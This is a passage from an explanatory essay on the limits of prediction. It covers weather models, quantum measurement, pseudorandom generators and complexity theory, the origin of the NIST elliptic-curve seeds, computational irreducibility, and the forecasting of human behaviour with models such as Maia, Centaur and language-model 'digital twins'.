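In a later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate the error in GraphCast's forecasts that comes from the starting state from the error that comes from the model. Besides adjusting the starting state, they ran an experiment in which they left it alone and adjusted the model, separately for each of 36 starting dates, until its forecast matched the next ten days of weather.

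Adjusting the starting state reduced the average error over ten days by 79%, adjusting the model reduced it by 76%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. We therefore can't tell from the size of the improvement which of them was wrong. A change to the model with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% as many as GraphCast contains, reduced the error on the tenth day by 71%.

Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast. With this rule, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without it, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14%. This suggests that many of the original adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own errors. The check can't detect errors that the two models share, and they may share some because both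 were trained on ERA5.

When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate correction to the model for each day, the error fell by 87%. A model with enough freedom can match a particular stretch of weather without describing the atmosphere any better. They say this makes them less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit. The 2025 result shows how closely someone who already knows the later weather can fit it. How far ahead someone with better instruments could forecast is still an open question.

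Machine-learning weather models don't show the rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based models do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that these models miss the effect of small-scale errors on large-scale weather because their training data leave out fast, small-scale motion. Their argument is another reason for caution about Vonich and Hakim's earlier suggestion that the effect might be small in the atmosphere itself.

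They tested this on a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full detail. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them. But the system itself did have the butterfly effect, so the effect's absence from a model doesn't prove that the atmosphere lacks it.

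Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that steps forward one day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the hourly version. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can add error, which may explain part of the difference.

A *coarse-grained description*, which keeps large-scale features and drops fine detail, can therefore predict those features better. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) apply this idea to forecasts between two weeks and two months ahead. They argue that machine-learning models do badly at this range largely because their training rewards them for predicting details that nobody can forecast so early. Their own model predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched a leading physics-based system, and did better on several measures in weeks five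 and six. So even a single predictor has different horizons for different features of the atmosphere. A forecaster may be able to say whether next month will be unusually wet without being able to say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

### Measurements that no instrument can predict

In the pond example, a predictor with the right equation and a perfect measurement would never be wrong. But many physicists believe that no instrument could gather the information needed to predict some quantum events.

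Suppose a physicist prepares an electron with its spin pointing up, then measures its spin along a horizontal axis. Quantum mechanics gives each of the two possible results a probability of 1/2. These probabilities are calibrated, but they don't help anyone predict which result will occur. Could someone with more information do better?

One argument that the physicist could not have predicted the second result relies on *complementarity*. Measuring one of these spins disturbs the other, so nobody can know both at once. Abbott and colleagues show that this makes the second result unpredictable for any instrument subject to the restriction. But the horizontal spin might still have had a definite value all along that the physicist could not read.

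A variation on one of their examples shows how this could happen. A sealed box has two buttons, X and Z, which each display 0 or 1. Pressing X sets Z's next display to the next digit on a list inside the box, and pressing Z does the same for X. Someone who has just pressed X can't work out what Z will display without looking inside. But the list, which might be something as orderly as the binary digits of π, fixes every answer, so the person who built the box could predict every result.

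*Value indefiniteness* is the stronger claim that nothing fixes the result before the measurement. Its main support is a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. The theorem applies to systems with at least three possible results, such as a particle whose spin along any axis can be +1, 0 or −1. If one tests whether the spin is 0 along each of three directions at right angles to one another, quantum mechanics predicts that the answer will be yes for exactly one.

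Kochen and Specker proved that the particle can't carry a ready-made answer for every direction if each answer doesn't depend on which other two directions the physicist measures with it. Any assignment of such answers to all the directions breaks the rule for at least one set of three.

The theorem shows that some measurements must have no result fixed in advance, but not which ones. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* uses a stronger version that identifies particular measurements of this kind. The paper argues that no predictor can be correct for such a measurement, whatever extractor it uses. A predictor that never made a mistake would have to get its answer from information available beforehand, without disturbing the particle. The result would then have been fixed in advance, which contradicts the theorem.

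This covers every instrument, whereas complementarity covers only instruments subject to its restriction. The difference matters for some devices that generate random numbers for cryptography by measuring quantum systems with only two possible results, like the electron's spin. The Kochen-Specker theorem doesn't apply to these systems. Abbott and colleagues point out that the case for their unpredictability seems to depend on complementarity, unless one simply assumes value indefiniteness as well.

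The stronger guarantee rests on three assumptions. The first is that the predictions of quantum mechanics are correct. The second is that if a measurement's result is fixed in advance, it doesn't depend on what else the physicist measures at the same time. The third is that the property the physicist prepared, such as the electron's vertical spin, has a definite value. Someone who rejects the second assumption can accept the theorem and still believe that every result is fixed in advance.

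### Determined but no easier to predict

Bohmian mechanics, which the physicist David Bohm published in 1952, is a theory of this kind. In this theory, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides its motion. The wave and the positions at one time fix all later positions, so it is deterministic.

In the electron experiment, a magnet splits the wave into an upper and a lower part. In the simplest case, an electron that starts in the upper half of the wave goes up and one that starts in the lower half goes down. The physicist reads the electron's direction as its spin. If the physicist reverses the magnet's field, an electron that starts in the upper half still goes up, but going up now counts as the opposite spin. The result therefore depends on the arrangement of the equipment as well as on the electron, which is how Bohmian mechanics avoids contradicting Kochen and Specker.

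A physicist cannot predict the result by first checking which half of the wave the electron is in, because the check changes the wave. If the electron turns out to be in the upper half, the wave that guides it from then on occupies only that region. This smaller wave also splits in two when it reaches the magnet, and the electron is equally likely to be in its upper or lower half, so the probability of each spin result is still 1/2.

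The same thing happens with every measurement, provided that particles are distributed within their waves as quantum mechanics predicts. The theory then gives the same probabilities as ordinary quantum mechanics, and nobody who has to measure the particles can make better predictions. An ideal simulator given the wave and every particle's position could predict every result. If physicists found particles with a different distribution, they might also be able to make better predictions than quantum mechanics allows, but no experiment has found such particles.

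## What a predictor can compute

In Bohmian mechanics, predictors fail because they can't measure the particles without changing the wave. A predictor can also have all the information it needs and fail because the calculation would take too long. Another predictor with the same data and more computing power may succeed.

### A generator with a 128-bit seed

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that looks random. The same seed always gives the same output. Online casinos use these programs to shuffle cards, and cryptographers use them to encrypt messages.

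Suppose someone chooses a 128-bit seed by tossing a coin, and a pseudorandom generator turns it into a million bits. Anyone who knows the seed can run the generator and predict every bit.

A predictor with unlimited computing power can do almost as well without the seed. It lists all 2^128 possible seeds and crosses off those that don't match the bits it has seen. It then predicts the next bit that most of the remaining seeds would produce. Each time it is wrong, it crosses off the seeds that would have produced the wrong bit, which are at least half of those remaining. After 128 mistakes only one seed is left, so the predictor makes at most 128 mistakes, however long the output is.

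If different seeds give unrelated outputs, as designers intend, about 2^(128−n) wrong seeds on average still match the output after n bits. After 200 bits that average is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the predictor has almost certainly found the right seed.

No real computer could work through that list. It contains about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a machine that tested a trillion of them every second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Cryptographers therefore define unpredictability for *efficient* predictors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length k. A generator is next-bit unpredictable if, for every efficient predictor A and every position i in the output,

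Pr[A(b₁…b_i) = b_{i+1}] ≤ 1/2 + ε(k).

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the output bits, the probability is over a random choice of seed, and ε(k) eventually falls below each of 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as k grows. The computer scientist Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that if a generator meets this condition, no efficient statistical test can distinguish its output from truly random bits.

| Predictor | Mistakes in a million bits |
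|---|---|
| Has the seed | 0 |
| Has unlimited computing power but no seed | at most 128 |
| Is efficient and has no seed | about 500,000, if the generator is secure |

The definition fixes the predictor before anyone chooses the seed. Otherwise no generator could meet the definition, because for every seed there is a fast program that has the seed written into it and can therefore predict the output. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that the fastest program for computing any one finite piece of data is one that prints it.

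The definition also concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so it guarantees nothing about seeds of exactly 128 bits. To give a guarantee for that length, a cryptographer has to state a limit on the predictor's computation, such as 2^100 steps, and the largest advantage a predictor could gain within that limit.

### The unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that any generator meets this definition. Johan Håstad and colleagues showed in 1999 that one exists if and only if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all inputs. Whether one-way functions exist is an open question, closely related to the P versus NP problem.

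P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. If P equals NP, an efficient method for finding one exists.

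Finding a seed is a problem of the same kind. A predictor could check whether any seed starting with 0 would produce the bits seen so far, settle each later digit in the same way, and have a complete seed after 128 checks. If P equals NP, an efficient predictor could do all of these checks, and no generator would meet the definition.

But a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that secure generators exist. It would show that some NP problems are hard in the worst case, whereas a generator has to be hard to predict for almost every seed. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) described it as an open question whether truly secure cryptography is possible. The question was still open in December 2026, because a proof that secure generators exist would also prove that P and NP differ, and P versus NP was still unsolved. Fortnow believes that P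 and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof. He also notes that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, in which case generators would fail the definition but still be safe in practice.

A stronger assumption failed in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions that involve three variables each. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that takes

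2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. Since this exponent grows more slowly than n, the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Pseudorandom generators require only that the time needed for prediction grow faster than every power of the seed length, so they don't depend on that hypothesis. The running time of the new algorithm still grows much faster than any power of n. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow explains that it doesn't lead to a faster solution for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

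The search for a 128-bit seed has the same difficulty. Written as a 3-SAT problem, it needs variables for the seed and for the generator's intermediate steps, which could easily bring the total to 10,000. If we ignore the unknown constant, the new algorithm's exponent would be in the thousands, while trying every seed takes only 2^128 attempts. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that existing 3-SAT solvers use.

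The refutation may matter more for some generators than others. Cryptographers can build generators from a problem called learning with errors, which is to recover a secret from equations that contain small random mistakes. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the new result to derive an attack on some versions of this problem that takes less than exponential time. ChatGPT wrote the derivation with prompting from Smart, and it assumes a theorem from recent preprints. The attack isn't practical, because it would outperform existing methods only on astronomically large instances of the problem.

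People therefore trust a particular generator mostly because skilled people have tried to break it and failed. Later attempts sometimes succeed. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

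### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. A badly chosen curve could make signatures easy to forge, so the standard included a 20-byte seed for each curve. Anyone could run the seed through the scrambling function SHA-1 and check that it produced one of the numbers defining the curve. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain where they came from.

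Someone who secretly knew how to break a rare kind of curve could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The best available story was more innocent: Jerry Solinas of the NSA was said to have made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", though nobody could find the sentence.

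In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its AI model Claude to find the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the method and confirms it by reproducing the seeds. Someone had initialized drand48, a standard random number generator, with the time on the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tried each group as a seed until one gave a valid curve. For P-256, one of the NIST curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

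drand48 is easy to predict. It multiplies a 48-bit number by a constant, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits. There are only about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and all the seeds that Valsorda lists were among the first 7,026 candidates after the generator started. To find them, someone who suspected drand48 would have had to check about 440 billion candidates, which is a small job for a modern computer.

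An efficient predictor for these seeds therefore existed all along, and the data had been public for 26 years. People lacked only the right guess about which program had produced the seeds.

The right guess would also have let someone predict seeds they had not seen. Three of the published seeds came from a single run of the generator on 15 May 1997, as candidates 2,185, 2,320 and 3,048. Someone who had traced only the first could have produced the other two by letting the program continue. But they could not have been sure which valid seeds the NSA would use, because three valid candidates between the second and third were never published. For unknown reasons, about half of the valid seeds are missing from the standard.

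The discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had about 2^30 seeds to choose from, even if it could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. In 2017, two cryptographers described a technique for steering the choice towards a hypothetical weak curve, but it would have needed about 2^70 seeds.

### Usable information

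The first 200 bits from a secure generator almost certainly determine the next one, yet they are useless to an efficient predictor. The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, doesn't reflect this difference because it takes no account of the work needed to use the information. Xu and colleagues designed their measure to do so. Recall that H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any model in the family V can achieve when it predicts Y. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest penalty when the models can also use the data X. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is the difference,

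I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Let X be the first 200 bits and Y the next one. Without X, no model can get the penalty below 1 bit. If V contains every possible model, X reduces the penalty to almost 0, so the usable information is about 1 bit. If V contains only efficient models, the penalty stays near 1 bit and the usable information is close to 0.

Processing data can't increase the Shannon information in it, but can increase the usable information. Suppose a predictor with unlimited computing power works out the seed from the 200 bits and passes it to an efficient predictor. The seed adds nothing that the 200 bits didn't already imply, but the efficient predictor can now get every later bit right. Usable information also depends on direction, since it is easy to compute the output from the seed and hard to do the reverse.

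In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues go further and separate what an observer with limited computing time can learn from what remains unpredictable to that observer. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average penalty of P's predictions.

They call the length of the chosen program *epiplexity* and its penalty *time-bounded entropy*. The output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity for an efficient observer, who can do no better than treat it as coin tosses, so the penalty for a million bits is about a million. An observer with unlimited time could use a program that gives equal weight to every possible seed, with a penalty of at most 128.

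Memory limits predictors too. Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009), in *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*, measure predictability by the long-run share of mistakes made by the best predictors in a class. Writing a_i for the digits of a binary sequence and f_i for a predictor's guesses, the share of mistakes in the first n digits is

(1/n) Σ (f_i ⊕ a_i),

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match. Their example is the binary digits of π. A short program can calculate all of them, but it needs more and more memory as it goes on. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many internal states. If it stopped making mistakes, it would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and so would the digits. The digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern, so the machine must keep making mistakes forever. This argument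 doesn't show how frequent they are.

### Computational irreducibility

The seed holder predicts a generator's output by running the generator. Even a predictor with complete information may have no quicker way to predict some systems than to run them. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called such systems *computationally irreducible* and conjectured in the 1980s that most systems are irreducible.

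Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all change at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next colour, black or white, to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Simulating 1,024 steps from a single black cell takes about a million cell updates. But after any number of steps that is a power of two, the only black cells are the two at the ends of the pattern, so a predictor who knows this can skip the simulation and place them 1,024 cells to the left and right of the start. No one knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30 or rule 110, which produce much less regular patterns.

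"No shortcut" is hard to define because a program can avoid producing the automaton's earlier rows without skipping any work. For example, it might calculate a slightly altered version of every row and correct only the last one. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore call a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, has to produce along the way data from which someone could quickly recover each earlier state. They prove that for such a process, no program can reach the nth state faster than the best simulation by more than a constant factor.

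They had no proof that any particular system meets this definition. Their candidates included rules 30 and 110, the equation the Freshman Apprentice used for the pond (calculated to a limited number of digits), and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The last seems to fail, because squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024 without calculating most of the powers in between, and with fast multiplication this takes far less time than listing them all. A process can look irreducible simply because someone hasn't thought of the shortcut.

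Even if a system were proved irreducible, some observers could still predict it. Someone with a computer that simulated the system at ten times its speed would know its future state before the system reached that state.

### Predicting blocks instead of cells

A predictor who doesn't need to know the state of every cell in a cellular automaton may find a shortcut even when there is none for predicting the full pattern. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) grouped an automaton's cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks follow exactly.

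In Rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The detailed pattern looks chaotic, but we can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three are black. Checking the possible cases shows that three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. Those five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine. So a block is full after three steps if and only if it and the blocks on both sides were full at the start.

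This gives an immediate forecast for any time, without simulation. For example, after 300 steps, a block will be full only if it and the 100 blocks on each side were full at the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which they regard as irreducible because it can carry out any computation a computer can. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30.

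Some of these descriptions leave very little to predict. From most starting rows, rule 146 soon has no full blocks. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern white, black, white, black, white, because no earlier row leads to it. Someone who marks only the blocks with this pattern can correctly predict that none will appear after the first step, but learns almost nothing about the automaton. A coarse-grained forecast is useful only if it keeps the features the observer cares about.

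### The halting problem

There are questions about programs that no algorithm can answer in every case, however long it runs. For example, Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose an algorithm H could correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H predicts that it won't. H is wrong about this case, so H cannot exist.

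No single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This limit doesn't apply to any one program, because either an algorithm that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" will be right about it. It also doesn't apply when the number of steps is fixed, since anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long.

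A proof can sometimes predict what a program will do when simulation cannot. One example is a program that searches the whole numbers above 5,040 for one that violates a certain inequality. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that the inequality holds for all these numbers if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Running the program could never have shown that the search would go on forever, but the 2026 proof of the hypothesis, reported by Computational Complexity, shows that it will.

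But mathematical proof has limits too. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for every formal system of axioms and rules of proof, some program runs forever, but the system can't prove that it does. This assumes that the system proves only true statements.

### Slightly more computing power

People and machines usually have to decide by a deadline, so the halting problem matters less for predicting them than how many steps they take to decide. Suppose Bob makes a decision by running a program for a billion steps. If Alice has a copy of the program and all its inputs, she can predict his decision by simulating him.

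A general-purpose simulator needs more steps than the program it simulates, but in the standard mathematical model the number increases only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the program's step count. For a program that takes a billion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 30, so Alice needs roughly 30 billion steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on her machine.

Bob can't always predict Alice in return. Suppose she has a program that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text up to Bob's time limit, and gives the opposite of its yes-or-no answer. No program that finishes within Bob's limit can match hers on every input, since it would give the wrong answer when the input was its own text. This is the idea behind the *time hierarchy theorem*, proved in the 1960s. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, Alice's time limit must exceed Bob's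 by a factor that grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length, n. For instance, a computer can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in about n².

The theorem shows that some computations can't be done much faster by another method. Even so, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Bob may be unpredictable to everyone with less computing power than he has, but only until one of them gets a better computer.

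To predict Bob's decision, Alice must also finish her simulation before he decides. If the simulation takes 30 times as many steps as Bob's program, her machine has to run more than 30 times as fast as his. She also needs his program and data. If Bob is a person, she has to infer them from what he says and does.

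## People and existing technology as predictors of people

People predict each other all the time from habits, character, and guesses about what others believe and want, even though nobody has a copy of another person's program. If Anna has caught the 8:15 train on 95% of working days for three years, a colleague can predict that she will catch it on a Tuesday two months from now and expect to be right 95% of the time.

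Habit helps less when something unusual happens, such as a strike that cancels the train. The colleague knows that Anna is conscientious and can expect her to still try to get to work. If Anna believes that a bus leaves at 8:30, she will probably go to the bus stop, even if she has never taken the bus before. She will do so even if the bus drivers are also on strike, as long as she doesn't know it. The colleague therefore has to work out what Anna believes, which may be false.

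Someone's past behaviour may fit several sets of beliefs and desires. A man who carries an umbrella every day of a rainy month may expect rain, or he may like having something to lean on. These explanations lead to different predictions for a day that is certain to be dry, and watching him on more rainy days won't show which is right. Bellot, Richens and Everitt study this problem in *The limits of predicting agents from behaviour*. They assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how well someone who has only watched the agent can predict what it will do in a new situation.

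### Does a predictor need to know what is inside?

The LessWrong post *prediction and capacity to represent* claims that an agent is predictable only if it has an internal structure that the predictor can represent. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that we can know when birds will migrate while knowing nothing about their insides. Another, Ilya Shpitser, wrote that prediction needs only a good statistical model of the observations.

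The birds show that the post's requirement is too strong. But Richard Kennaway replied that a statistical model is enough only for someone who never interacts with the agent. Suppose a shop notices that customers who pick up a basket spend more. It can use baskets to predict spending, but to predict what will happen if the staff hand everyone a basket, it also needs to know whether carrying one causes people to spend more.

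Another reply was that the manager still only needs to know which inputs lead to which outputs, not how customers' minds work. One commenter said they know that pressing the pedal makes their car go and that neglecting the oil makes it break, but they couldn't build or repair an engine. Similarly, a trial can show that a drug helps patients even if the drug works differently from how its designers intended. Kennaway called this a wrong model that got lucky. That seems to undervalue the trial, which would be equally good evidence if nobody had proposed a mechanism.

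A predictor can treat a person as a black box, but the person's past behavior may not cover the situation at hand. One commenter compared black-box predictors to investors who trade on patterns in past prices and do well until something happens that doesn't fit the patterns.

### Pressing one of two buttons

Even a crude black-box predictor can beat chance. Aaronson describes a program that tries to predict each key a person presses as they type G and H in any order they like. It takes the last few presses and checks which key the person pressed after the same sequence earlier. If the person has followed GGG with H eight times and with G twice, for example, it predicts H. The program regularly got about 70% of presses right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

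In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. A screen showed a series of letters, and the participants noted which letter was visible when they first became aware of their decision. The researchers then used a computer to look for patterns of brain activity that came before left or right presses. According to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, these patterns predicted the choice with 55–60% accuracy up to seven seconds before people were aware of it, and up to eight seconds before they moved.

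A replication shows how far this kind of test is from predicting someone's decisions live. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) selected 12 people who didn't strongly favour either button and scanned them in ten five-minute runs. For each run, they combined the brain activity before all the left presses into one pattern, and did the same for the right presses. They trained a program on the patterns from nine runs and tested it on those from the tenth. The program therefore classified patterns built from several decisions that the researchers had already sorted by outcome, while a live predictor would have only one noisy recording of each decision.

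Aaronson points out that the key-press program did better without a scanner. The tasks differ, since Soon's participants made their choices many seconds apart. Soon's team also argued that earlier presses did not explain their results. Aaronson suggests testing the scanner against a program that is given only the previous presses.

Neither method gets close to complete prediction. If both buttons are equally likely, predicting the next press with certainty takes 1 bit of information. A predictor that is right 60% of the time, and equally confident every time, has about 0.03 bits of usable information, and one that is right 70% of the time has about 0.12 bits.

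Aaronson thinks that how accurate a prediction is and how far ahead it is made both matter for the debate about free will. Predicting people's decisions a minute ahead with 99% accuracy would be startling. Predicting them with 51% accuracy would not be, and neither would predicting a movement a tenth of a second before it happens, when it is more like a reflex than a choice.

### Where people go and how their lives turn out

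Some everyday behaviour is much easier to predict than button presses. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of mobile-phone records from about 50,000 people. Their target was the phone tower each person would be near in the next hour. Given where someone had already been, the remaining uncertainty S was typically about 0.8 bits. If the person visits N places, the highest accuracy Π that any predictor could achieve from these records satisfies

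S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability Π. For someone who visits 70 places, S = 0.8 gives Π of about 93%, which was also the average that Song and colleagues reported.

That 93% is an upper limit, and no program in the study reached it. Guessing the place where a person was most often found at a given hour was right about 70% of the time. The limit applies only to predictors that rely on past locations, so a friend who knows that someone has a flight tomorrow could do better.

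Predictions of how people's lives will turn out, years ahead, have been far less successful. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge in 2020. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers scored them with

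R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that predicts the average for every family scores about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average for every family. A simple model that used four pieces of information did almost as well as the best entries.

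The teams probably didn't fail because of poor technique, since there were many of them and their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. But they all had the same survey data, so we can't infer much from their failure about how well someone with different information could predict, such as a teacher who sees the child every day. Some of the outcomes also depended on other people, so predicting an eviction, for example, meant predicting the landlord as well as the tenant.

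### Chess players

The strongest chess programs are not the best at predicting human moves. An engine such as Stockfish looks for the best move, and people often play a different one. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of models trained on human games. Maia, a far weaker player than Stockfish or Leela, another strong engine, matched slightly more than half of the moves people made at best, while the two stronger engines matched fewer than half.

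Its latest successor, Maia-3, correctly predicted the next move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast online games (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). The original Maia models scored 51.6% on the same positions. The test left out each game's first ten moves, which are easy to memorise, and moves made after a player had fallen below 30 seconds on the clock.

Maia-3 uses the current position, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings. The previous positions are almost irrelevant to which move is best, but they improved its predictions substantially, presumably because people follow plans.

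Monroe and colleagues also trained the same type of network on games that Leela had played against itself. The resulting network made Leela strong enough to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore produce a good predictor of people or a very strong player, depending on what it learns to predict.

If success on one move doesn't affect the next, a predictor with 57.1% accuracy has about a 0.4% chance of getting ten moves in a row right, even though it is given the real position before each guess. The 57.1% is for predicting players of a given rating, not for one person the model has been tailored to. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on one player's games improved predictions of that player.

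### Choices in psychology experiments

A model called Centaur covers a much wider range of decisions. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) took Llama, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on data from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. In these experiments, 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices. The researchers kept back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

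Centaur predicted a person's next response from the instructions and that person's earlier responses. Its average penalty, using natural logarithms, was 0.44, the same as if it had given every actual response a probability of 64%. The penalty was 0.56 (57%) for specialised psychological models and 0.58 (56%) for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did better than both in an experiment whose cover story was not in its training data, about magic carpets instead of spaceships.

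Predicting one response at a time is easier than predicting a whole session in advance. Suppose someone chooses option A 55 times in a row and then switches to B for the remaining 45 choices. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once. But if it sees only the first choice and has to predict the rest in advance, it will predict A every time and be wrong 45 times.

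Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem in Centaur. They gave it a game in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated player's next choice well. But when it played by itself, it adapted poorly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched options. In another game, people explored more when they had more turns left, but Centaur did not.

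Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results for the second game. When Centaur played it on its own, it earned about as many points as people did and explored about as much. Both findings may be correct, because a simulation can match people's average earnings without matching how their choices change over time. Namazova and colleagues also tried a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

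Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that prediction is not the same as explanation. They may well be right, but people can be predictable to Centaur even if it works nothing like a human mind.

### Simulations of particular people

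Several research groups have used language models to imitate particular individuals, often under the name "digital twins". Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. Each had a two-hour conversation with an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, and then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes. For each question, the researchers gave a language model information about one person, withheld that person's answer, and asked the model to answer as they would. Two weeks later the participants took the survey again. These are the results from the November 2026 version of the paper, which uses a newer language model than the original:

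| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic information | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

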